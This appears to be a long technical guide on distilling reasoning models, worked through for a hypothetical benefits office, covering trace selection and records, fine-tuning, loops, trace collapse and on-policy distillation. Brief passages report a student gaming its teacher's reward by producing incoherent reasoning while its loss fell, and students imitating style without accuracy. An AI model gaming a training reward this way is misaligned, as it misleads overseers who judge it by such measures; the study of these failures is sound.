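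In a more recent test, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (*Compress-Distill*, 2026) collected about 283,000 traces with correct answers from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, and had two other models rewrite them at 9% to 21% of their original length. They then trained four students on the full and shortened versions. The table gives the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly when the researchers trained all of its parameters. The "shortened" columns use the better of the two rewritten versions.

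| Student | Qwen teacher, full | Qwen teacher, shortened | gpt-oss teacher, full | gpt-oss teacher, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 77.6 |

Training on full traces gave higher accuracy than training on shortened ones for every student and both teachers. But shortening cut the training text to 12–30% of its original size, made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and made the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, shortening the traces by rewriting them worked better than cutting them off at the same length.

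The two teachers, gpt-oss and Qwen, solved almost the same number of questions, but the gpt-oss traces were about half as long. Every student did at least as well with gpt-oss as with Qwen. Part of the reason is probably the limit of 8,192 tokens that Griot and colleagues set for each answer. Students trained on full traces reached that limit on up to 15.4% of questions, and this happened most often to the two weaker students when they had learned from Qwen. For the office, a naturally concise teacher therefore seems a better choice than a wordy one whose traces are shortened afterwards.

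Some of the length is clearly useful. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, the average trace fell from 11,600 tokens to about 300, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Training a model to answer with less reasoning can also lower its accuracy on harder problems. Silvestri and Cetin trained Qwen3-4B to answer from cut-off traces, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K with 256 tokens of reasoning from 55% to 86%. On harder mathematics problems with the full 8,192 tokens, the accuracy of a model trained the same way fell from 34% to 24%.

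As a compromise, Li and colleagues trained the student on full traces for hard questions and bare answers for easy ones. On one science test, this student scored 38.9% and wrote about 13% less than a student trained only on full traces, which scored 37.6%. The office can't use bare answers, but it can accept short traces for simple claims. Of the four traces, it picks at random among those that pass, because always picking the shortest would favour traces that skip the search for exceptions.

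Given these results, the office should use the test on 500 past claims only to narrow the candidate teachers to the two or three best. It should then choose between those by training a trial student on a few thousand traces from each.

### The record for each trace

An auditor who sees only the final 100,000 traces can't tell how the office made them or what it threw away. The office should therefore save a record for every trace, including the rejected ones. This is an invented record for the claimant above, with the hashes abbreviated:

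| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trace | Claim 048213, sample 2 of 4 |
| Question source and licence | Office's claim generator, version 1.3, seed 48213; letter worded by the teacher; office owns the text, rules are public law |
| Overlap with tests | Facts compared with all reserved test claims; no match |
| Teacher | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Apache 2.0; hash of weights 7c1e…90ab |
| Software and hardware | Name and version of the program that ran the teacher; two H100s; two bytes per parameter |
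| Prompt | Template 5, hash b204…3fd7; full text stored with the trace |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6; top-p 0.95; limit 16,384 tokens; seed 902 |
| Output | 7,412 tokens; hash e85a…11c6 |
| Verifier | Version 2.1; decision "qualifies" correct; total 78 correct; average 15.6 correct; rule correct |
| Outcome and reason | Kept. All four samples reached the right decision and three passed every check; this one drawn at random from the three. Sample 3 rejected for counting weeks instead of averaging |

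Temperature and top-p control how often the software picks less probable tokens, and the seed fixes its random choices. Even with all three, an auditor may not get the same text again, because machines round numbers differently. She can use the settings to check that the teacher typically produces traces like this one, and the stored text and its hash to confirm what it produced on that occasion. If the office uses a model to shorten the traces, it should keep the originals and also record that model and its prompt.

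The rejected traces let an auditor look for bias in the selection, and they take up little space, since all 400,000 samples come to roughly 13 GB of text. If the verifier rejected a quarter of the traces in which a claimant mentions epilepsy but only a tenth of the others, she would want to know why. She can also apply a stricter verifier later and count how many of the accepted traces fail. Neither check can rule out that dispositions pass to the student through text in which no filter finds anything wrong.

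### The teacher's compute

Four samples for each of 100,000 claims, at 8,000 tokens each, make 3.2 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, so the teacher needs

2 × 32 billion × 3.2 billion ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is more than five times the 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations needed for one training pass over the 100,000 traces that the office keeps. The estimate excludes the operations needed to process the claims and rules, and the extra operations that long texts require. If one claim in twenty yields no usable trace, the total rises by about 5%.

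At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second on two H100s, the job takes about 444 hours and costs around $1,800. That speed may be optimistic. Guha and colleagues used 22,000 H100-hours to generate 1.2 million traces with a teacher of the same size. If those traces averaged 11,600 tokens, like the sample they measured, each H100 generated about 176 tokens a second, compared with the 1,000 assumed here. At that rate, the office would need about 5,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $10,000.

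The office could save most of that by sampling each claim only until one trace passes, as Griot and colleagues did. If nine traces in ten pass, it would need about 1.1 samples per claim instead of 4. But it would then not know whether a passing trace was typical of the teacher or a lucky guess. A sensible compromise is to draw four samples for claims that are close to a limit or involve an exception, and to stop at the first passing trace for the rest.

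## Training the student on a fixed set of traces

With 100,000 traces chosen and recorded, the office can begin supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### The loss

The loss is the same as in pretraining, with one change. Each example consists of a question x, here the claim and the extract from the rules, and the text y that the teacher wrote, which is the trace followed by the answer. The student needs to learn to write y, not x, so the software leaves the question's tokens out of the sum. This is called masking:

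L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Suppose that the trace for the claimant with 78 hours over five weeks had only three tokens, and the answer one more. An untrained student might assign them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| "78" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "÷5" | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| "=15.6" | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| "qualifies" | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 3.32. Most of it comes from the division, so training changes the student most at that step. If the probability of "=15.6" rose to 0.4, the loss would fall to 1.94.

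Every token has the same weight in this sum. In a real trace of 8,000 tokens, the decision makes up roughly one term in 8,000, so a student can reach a low loss largely by predicting routine phrases. The probabilities also depend on the teacher's earlier tokens. If the student would have written 79 where the teacher wrote 78, the software still computes the next term as though the student had written 78.

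### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek achieved a lot with this simple loss in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes six students, built on Qwen and Llama models and trained by SFT alone. DeepSeek trained them for two or three passes over 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, and the rest were tasks such as writing and translation.

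The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, an earlier edition of the mathematics competition mentioned above, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The "majority" column uses the most common answer among 64 attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 |
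| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 86.7 | 71.5 |

With a majority vote, the 7-billion-parameter student did as well on AIME as the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model could solve most of the problems, but not reliably. The office could likewise run each claim several times and use the most common decision, if its one graphics card is fast enough.

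DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student distilled from R1. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% after similar training, but it is less directly comparable with the 7-billion-parameter student because it came from an older Qwen generation. In other early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) supports the 32-billion-parameter result. It reports that SFT on R1's answers to only 920 old AIME problems beat the best models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone.

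These comparisons leave out the cost of the teacher, which DeepSeek had to train by reinforcement learning. A developer can also combine the two methods, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve its students substantially. For an office that can download a teacher for free, SFT is the better place to start.

Hugging Face has since reproduced the 7-billion-parameter student with fewer than half as many traces. Its *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes a model trained on 350,000 of R1's traces, which scored 52.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's student scored 51.3% in the same test, about four points below the figure DeepSeek reported. Hugging Face attributes that gap to the number of attempts sampled, which matters because the exam has only 30 problems.

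Newer models have overtaken DeepSeek's students, and better base models are a large part of the reason. In the comparison by Griot and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B scored 15 points higher than the older Llama-3.1-8B, the base of one of DeepSeek's students, when both were trained on the same Qwen traces. Newer models have also overtaken R1, the teacher of DeepSeek's students. DeepSeek reports about 75% for R1 on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the office's teacher, scored 78.1% in the tests by Ettinger and colleagues, although the two teams may have tested somewhat differently.

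### Full fine-tuning or adapters

Full fine-tuning changes all 8 billion parameters. The machine has to store each parameter, its gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss) and two running averages for Adam, the usual optimisation method. With common settings this takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, so the office needs two H100s with 80 GB each.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory. It leaves each large matrix of parameters W as it is and learns a small addition:

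W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and B and A have a rank of 64, then B is 4,096 × 64 and A is 64 × 4,096. Together they contain about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in W. LoRA also helps with auditing, because the base model's file keeps its original hash and an auditor can remove the adapter to see exactly what the office's training changed.

How much accuracy LoRA loses depends on the student. On full traces, Griot and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did 5 to 6 points worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while Qwen3.5-9B lost at most 0.4 points. A plausible reason is that the newer Qwen base had already learned to reason at length and needed less change. Olmo 3's midtraining included reasoning traces, so LoRA might suit it too. In the example, the office uses LoRA for quick trials and full fine-tuning for the final model.

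### Context length and long traces

The context length is the maximum number of tokens the software processes as one sequence, and it must cover the rules, the claim, the trace and the answer. If an example is too long, the software usually cuts off the end, so the student trains on reasoning that never reaches a decision. DeepSeek used 32,768 tokens for its students. The same limit suits the office because its teacher's traces were at most 16,384 tokens long, which leaves another 16,384 for the rules and the claim.

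Shortening the reasoning in traces to save computation can do more harm than removing it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students trained on traces with full reasoning completed 41.5% of website tasks, and those trained without reasoning completed 33.6%. When the researchers cut each block of reasoning to 500 characters, the figure fell to 31.0%, and at 250 characters it was 26.8%. The students had probably learned to stop reasoning partway through.

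Which part of a trace is removed seems to matter. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), students trained on traces with the middle removed did better than students trained on only the beginning or only the end. On average, they even beat students trained on the full traces. But the office wants to send claimants the reasoning, and a student trained without the middle might jump from the rule to the decision, so the office should keep its traces whole.

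### How many passes

An epoch is one pass through the training set. Developers commonly choose the number of epochs by tracking the loss on examples kept out of training and stopping when it begins to rise. For long reasoning traces, this probably stops training too early. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared one to eight epochs on 8-billion-parameter models. This rule would have stopped training after about two, but the quality of the answers held steady or improved up to eight.

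Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger effect. They trained Olmo 3 7B, the office's base model, for 51,200 steps with one trace per step, and varied the number of different traces. The model scored 17.7% on AIME 2024 after one pass over 51,200 traces and 42.3% after sixteen passes over 3,200. The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training set. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy peaked at eight passes and then fell.

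The office needn't throw away most of its traces because of this result, since the experiment held the number of steps fixed and the office can run several passes over all 100,000. The experiment does suggest that one pass is too few. A model that memorises its training set may also reproduce passages from it, which is a privacy risk, but the office's claimants are invented, which removes most of that risk. The office plans to make three passes, save a checkpoint after each, and choose between the checkpoints by how well they decide claims it has set aside.

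### What the training costs

By the 6 × N × D estimate, one pass takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training software might achieve 40% of that. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

3.8 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 96,000 seconds ≈ 27 GPU-hours

Three passes take 80 GPU-hours, which cost $160 at $2 an hour. But the questions still have to be processed even though they are masked. If the claim and the rules average 4,000 tokens, the total rises by half, to 120 GPU-hours and $240, or two and a half days on two H100s.

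The assumed speed may be optimistic. Kopiczko and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours on one H100 for 51,200 training steps, using examples of at most 10,000 tokens. At that rate, three passes over 100,000 traces would take up to 141 hours. Even so, training costs much less than the $1,800 or more the office spent generating the traces, so the office can afford to repeat training with different settings.

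### Compounding error

During training, the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the resulting problem, known as exposure bias. Once the student departs from the kind of text it trained on, each further token depends on a context that training may not have covered. For example, if the student adds 12 and 20 and gets 34, its next step is also more likely to be wrong, because it may have seen few traces that contain such a mistake.

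Long traces give these errors more chances to start. If a student makes a serious error once every 10,000 tokens on average, it has a 97% chance of completing a 300-token explanation without one, but only a 45% chance of completing an 8,000-token trace without one.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case limit on how far the student's output distribution can drift from the teacher's. The limit grows in proportion to L²ε, where L is the length of the trace and ε is the average error per token on the teacher's text, because a longer trace has more places to slip and more text after each slip. The formula is of little use for estimating the actual drift, since the distance between the two distributions can never exceed 1, while L²ε is 6,400 for the slip rate above.

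In practice, students can recover from errors. Reasoning traces contain rechecks, and a student that learns to recheck may correct its sum of 12 and 20 to 32. The office's verifier rejects traces with a wrong final total but accepts those in which the teacher makes an error and then corrects it. These are probably among the most useful examples. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on teachers' text transferred their abilities about as well as training on the student's own attempts. Compounding error therefore doesn't rule out SFT, but it is a reason to test for failures and perhaps to add on-policy distillation, which Lu presents as more efficient.

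### Loops, unfinished traces and imitation

The most visible failure is an endless loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems, while its teacher looped in 4%. The student looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

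They attribute part of this to how a student handles choices it has not learned to make. Suppose that at some point in a claim the teacher turns to the one relevant exception 70% of the time and restates the rule 30% of the time. A student that has not learned which of five exceptions is relevant spreads the 70% evenly over them, giving each 14%. Restating the rule, still at 30%, becomes the most probable step. At temperature 0 the student restates the rule, reaches the same choice again and may repeat this indefinitely.

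A higher temperature lets the student escape most loops. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap, because the student still hasn't learned the right step and its answers remain longer than the teacher's. If the office wants the same claim to always get the same decision, a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed is a better choice than temperature 0.

Other traces are cut off at the token limit. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B finished only 24% of its answers within 30,000 tokens after one training pass, and 89% after 32 passes. Much of the benefit of repetition may therefore come from the model learning to stop. The office should send any unfinished claim to a member of staff and never treat it as a refusal.

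A student that imitates the teacher's style without its accuracy is harder to detect, because its traces look normal and its loss can be low. Griot and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers without reasoning and got a lower final loss than with full traces, since short answers are easy to predict. But accuracy was also lower than with full traces, at 78.1% versus 86.2% with LoRA and 55.0% versus 86.6% with full fine-tuning.

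Traces with wrong answers can also teach a student to score well. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on one set of traces that ended in correct answers and, separately, on another that ended in wrong ones. After sixteen passes, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, while the model trained on correct answers scored 23.4%. Harder problems may again explain the difference, but the result also suggests that SFT largely teaches a way of working and relies on knowledge the base model already has. Olmo 3 has presumably seen far more algebra than benefit rules, so the office can't assume that its own student would learn as well from wrong traces.

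### Reasoning-trace collapse

A student that has learned to write out its reasoning can stop doing so after further training. This could happen if the rules change and the office updates its model with 2,000 recent decisions, each with a short explanation but no trace. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang tested this kind of update in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) on four reasoning models, including the Llama student from DeepSeek's series. They used LoRA to train each model for three epochs on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning trace.

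They called a trace valid if it was complete, contained some text and could be separated from the answer. They classed the rest as empty, missing or cut off. They also measured accuracy separately for the responses with valid traces. The table gives the percentage of traces that were valid after training, with each model's default format, on the new chemistry task and on the GSM8K school problems.

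| Model | Chemistry | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 60 |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60 | 45 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0 | 58 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0 | about 100 |

An accuracy test would have missed much of this. On chemistry, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B rose to between 50% and 57% while their traces disappeared. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 80% overall but was 98% when it still wrote a valid trace. The model could still reason well but did so less often. At the benefits office, such a model might pass a test of its decisions but give claimants no reasons.

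Small formatting details had large effects. A developer whose data have no traces can either omit the markers that enclose a trace or include them with nothing between them. With empty markers, Llama-R1-8B kept 71% of its traces on chemistry and all of them on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B did better without the markers, which are included by default.

Twist and colleagues tested two remedies. One keeps the empty markers but masks them in the loss, so the model is never trained to write an empty trace. This preserved far more traces in Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, though it lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K. The other adds new traces from a teacher model, GPT-5-mini. It worked very well for Qwen and Llama but badly for Olmo, which produced valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% under masking. Most of Olmo's broken traces ended before the token limit, so endless loops can't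 be the main cause.

The Olmo result is a warning for the office, although the office's situation differs because it starts from the base version, which has no finished reasoning style to lose, and its traces come from a larger Olmo model. The study also used only 256 questions per test, always at temperature 0. When the rules change, the office should have its stored teacher write traces for the new rules and mix them with some of the old ones. After every update, it should measure the share of valid traces as well as the accuracy of the decisions.

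## Training the student on its own attempts

During SFT, the office's student only continues the teacher's text, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the student write an attempt at a claim and the teacher score every token.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea to DAgger, a 2011 method in which a learner acts and an expert then shows what it would have done in the same situation. The method reduces the worst-case compounding error described above, but only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

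### From an attempt to an update

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The student writes an attempt at a claim. The software stores the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the same tokens. It doesn't have to write anything, so a single pass over the text is enough.
3. The software subtracts one log-probability from the other to get a reward for each token:

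   rⱼ = log p_teacher(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log p_student(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

4. The software adjusts the student's parameters to make tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable, in proportion to the size of the reward.

Suppose the student adds the claimant's first two weeks, 12 and 20 hours, and writes 34 instead of 32. It then begins to recheck the sum.

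| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "34" | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "Check" | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.69 |

The student becomes less likely to write 34 and more likely to recheck after a mistake. It could not learn to recheck from a fixed trace that never contains the mistake.

Without the recheck, the student would reach a total of 80 hours, an average of exactly 16 and a refusal, since the rule requires fewer than 16. The refusal would be penalised very little, because a teacher given the total of 80 would also predict a refusal, so a good score for the final decision is no evidence that the decision is right. Lu shows this with a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong answer at the end.

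A negative reward also doesn't indicate what the student should have written instead. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the student gives 33 a probability of 0.3 and 32 only 0.01, most of the increase goes to 33, and later attempts have to correct that too. The software can avoid this by comparing the two models' probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position. In practice, though, scoring only the chosen token is often enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that it worked about as well as comparing the 64 most probable tokens.

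### Reverse and forward KL

Averaged over many attempts, the total reward is the negative of a quantity called the reverse KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), so raising the reward lowers the reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the roles of the two models:

reverse KL = average over the student's text of (log p_student − log p_teacher)

forward KL = average over the teacher's text of (log p_teacher − log p_student)

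Both are zero when the models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. SFT on the teacher's traces reduces forward KL, because forward KL is the ordinary SFT loss plus a teacher term that doesn't depend on the student.

The two measures differ in which errors they punish most. Suppose that, after restating the rule, the teacher adds up the hours half the time and looks for exceptions the other half, and almost never decides at once. Two small students each copy this imperfectly:

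| Next step | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the hours | 49.95% | 40% | 98% |
| Look for exceptions | 49.95% | 40% | 1.9% |
| Decide at once | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| **Forward KL** | | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| **Reverse KL** | | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Forward KL favours student A, which keeps both of the teacher's habits but skips the reasoning in a fifth of cases. Reverse KL favours student B, which has mostly given up one good habit but hardly ever does anything the teacher would not. For benefit decisions, B's fault is usually less serious. But B's attempts are less varied, and a majority vote over several attempts helps less when they all follow the same path.

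### What the method saves

Much of the interest in on-policy distillation comes from a comparison that Alibaba published for its Qwen3 models, which Lu quotes:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave the better result with a tenth of the computation. One reason is that reinforcement learning gives a single reward for a whole attempt, while the teacher gives 8,000 rewards for an attempt of 8,000 tokens. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude the computation used to produce the teacher.

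Lu tried to reproduce the result at Thinking Machines. SFT on 400,000 prompts, with traces from QwQ-32B, brought the base version of Qwen3-8B to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%, using 1.66 × 10²⁰ operations for the teacher and student together. Lu estimates that reaching 70% by SFT would take about 2 million prompts, or 1.5 × 10²¹ operations for training the student and another 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher to write the traces. The saving is therefore

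1.5 × 10²¹ / 1.66 × 10²⁰ ≈ 9 times

for a developer who already has the traces, and

(1.5 + 3.4) × 10²¹ / 1.66 × 10²⁰ ≈ 30 times

for one who has to generate them.

But Lu extrapolated the figure of 2 million prompts from smaller SFT runs, so the saving is only an estimate. The true saving would be larger if SFT stalled before reaching 70%, and smaller if a better SFT recipe were used. Lu mentions a DeepSeek student of the same size that reached 86% by SFT, on an unreported number of prompts.

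In another of Lu's experiments, a student came close to its teacher's AIME score after 5,120 attempts at a single problem, so the office can reuse its hardest claims many times. Lu also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat examples, which lowered the model's instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. When the benefit rules change, the office could update its model and then use the previous version as a teacher to restore its reasoning habits, although Lu did not test this on reasoning traces.

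### Teachers that do not fit

A higher-scoring teacher isn't always a better one. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with two different teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same student after reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored slightly higher than JustRL. The smaller student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and JustRL when JustRL was the teacher, but it didn't improve at all with the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

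They also tried to improve JustRL-1.5B by using the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher. JustRL-1.5B lost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher.

Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and be able to teach something the student's training has not already covered. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned from the same traces as the small one, so it had little new to teach. They measured compatibility by listing each model's most probable tokens at every position and counting how many appeared on both lists. The overlap rose from about 72% to over 91% in a successful run and stayed flat in failing runs. The office can compute this figure on a few hundred attempts before it commits to a teacher.

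Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*. With 7-billion-parameter students, a larger teacher's corrections conflicted with each other, so the changes to the parameters partly cancelled out. Corrections from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning were about three times as consistent. That teacher's strongest corrections fell more often at the start of sentences and on choices such as whether to check a result, while the larger teacher's fell more often on technical details such as digits. With 1.5-billion-parameter students, the two teachers' corrections initially differed less in consistency, so conflict can't be the whole explanation.

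The two models must also share a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. If the student writes "15.6" as one token and the teacher's tokeniser splits it into three, the software can't simply subtract one log-probability from the other. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists tokeniser mismatches among the causes of unreliable feedback and treats methods for bridging them mainly as future work. The office avoided the problem by choosing two Olmo models. A developer whose models have different tokenisers can still use SFT.

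### Long attempts and misleading losses

The teacher's scores become less useful as an attempt gets longer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over unfinished attempts at different points. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's own. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points, probably because the text had drifted far from what the teacher would write. In training, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per attempt worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training eventually became unstable. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the end of its attempts, then earlier in them.

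The office's traces average 8,000 tokens, which is close to the range where problems began. Because each token has its own reward, the office can cut off training attempts at 7,000 tokens. The student would then get no training on the last part of longer traces at this stage, so the office should check that it still finishes them.

A student can also get worse while its training loss falls. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which usually gives short answers, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. The teacher's scores penalised early answers, so the student wrote longer and longer reasoning that it could not keep coherent. At points where the student could either answer or continue reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 74% to 7% within 100 training steps, below the teacher's 30%. By then, only 8% of its continuations reached the correct answer, compared with 60% of the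 teacher's from the same points. The loss rose over the first 20 steps but then fell, as the student learned to match the teacher's uncertain predictions about incoherent text.

A low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's output, which is why Lu calls this reward "unhackable". This result shows why that guarantee is weak: after a page of nonsense, the teacher may assign high probability to more nonsense. The office should therefore track accuracy, length and the share of finished attempts throughout training, and not rely on the loss.

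### Starting from fixed traces

SFT on the teacher's traces before on-policy distillation is often called a cold start, and it prevents many of these failures. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 traces from its teacher. The student then learned more steadily from its own attempts and reached higher accuracy than one that had skipped SFT.

The benefit of extra passes over a teacher's solutions may not appear until after on-policy distillation. Hong and colleagues prepared 1.5-billion-parameter students with one to four passes, after which all of them scored between 45.7% and 47.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. After 100 steps of on-policy distillation, the student given one pass scored 45.9% and the student given four scored 56.2%. They ran each training only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it's a reason for the office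 to reconsider its plan to pick an SFT checkpoint by accuracy alone. If the checkpoints from the second and third passes score about the same, the third is probably the better starting point.

Li and colleagues got better results when they worded the same mathematics problems in the format used to train the teacher. Ai2 has published Olmo's training examples, so the office can look up that format.

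### Scoring the attempts in advance

Standard on-policy distillation keeps the teacher in memory throughout training. The office would need 64 GB for the teacher on top of 128 GB for training the student, which is more than two H100s can hold.

*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) avoids running the teacher during training. The student writes all its attempts immediately after SFT, the teacher scores them once, and the software stores the scores. During training, the software recomputes only the student's probabilities. This works if the student changes so little that its old attempts remain typical of what it would write. On AIME 2024, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 63.7% after SFT, 68.5% after standard on-policy distillation and 69.9% with stored scores. The exam is short, so the last two results are best treated as equal. Excluding SFT, the standard method took 120 GPU-hours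 and the new one took 30 (10 for writing the attempts, 4 for scoring them and 16 for training).

The method depends on using the same teacher for both stages. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for the SFT traces and QwQ-32B for the scores, the standard method lost 3.7 points and the stored-score method lost 6.8, leaving the student slightly worse than it was after SFT. This is consistent with the finding that a teacher must have something new to offer, because a teacher that wrote the traces can still do things the student failed to learn from them.

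One reason for the loss is style. A second teacher may give a low probability to "therefore" because it usually writes "so", and training treats that penalty the same way as one for a wrong sum. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD 2.0*, estimate how much the two models typically disagree about each token and subtract that from the score. With a mismatched teacher, this correction raised two students' average mathematics results by 1.0 and 3.1 points. The office doesn't need it because Olmo 3.1 Think 32B serves as both teachers.

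Training on stored scores can also produce a worse student than SFT does. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, tested stored scores on questions that require several rounds of searching for information. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student's average score was 45.2 after SFT, 48.4 after standard on-policy distillation, and 42.1 with stored scores. They attribute the poor result to storing only one number per token. For example, that number can indicate that the probability of "34" should fall from 0.5 to 0.05, but not where the other 0.45 should go, so the student may spread it over many poor alternatives. If the student made new attempts, the teacher could score those alternatives, but stored attempts never change.

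Sun and colleagues therefore also stored both models' probabilities for several candidate tokens at selected positions. The student then scored 49.5 after 13.8 GPU-hours of training, compared with 146 for the standard method. The 13.8 hours exclude creating the stored data, which took up less than 8 GiB. Deciding a claim is more like mathematics than search, since the student is given both the letter and the rules. Even so, the extra probabilities take little space to store and give an auditor more to examine.

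Wu and colleagues used 17,000 mathematics problems. If 17,000 new claims also took 30 GPU-hours, the office would pay about $60. The office can afford to try the method and keep the SFT student if the result is no better.

### When to add reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so it can't be expected to correct the teacher's own mistakes. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can, because its reward depends on whether the answer is right. Lu describes reinforcement learning as a search that uses most of its computation to try out strategies until one works. Once a model has found a good strategy, distillation can teach it to another model with far less computation. In his experiment, a model needed 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a certain level of performance. A fresh copy of the same base model, with the first model as its teacher,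 reached that level in fewer than 10 steps.

The office should therefore distil first. It should add reinforcement learning only if the student roughly matches the teacher and both still get the same kinds of claim wrong. The student must already decide some of those claims correctly, because if every attempt fails, there are no correct ones to reinforce. A program must also be able to check the answers. The office's program can do this for hours and income, but not for rules that call for judgement.

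The teacher's scores are a poor substitute for a verifier. In tests by Li and colleagues, a correct attempt received a higher average reward than a wrong one in only about three out of four random pairs.

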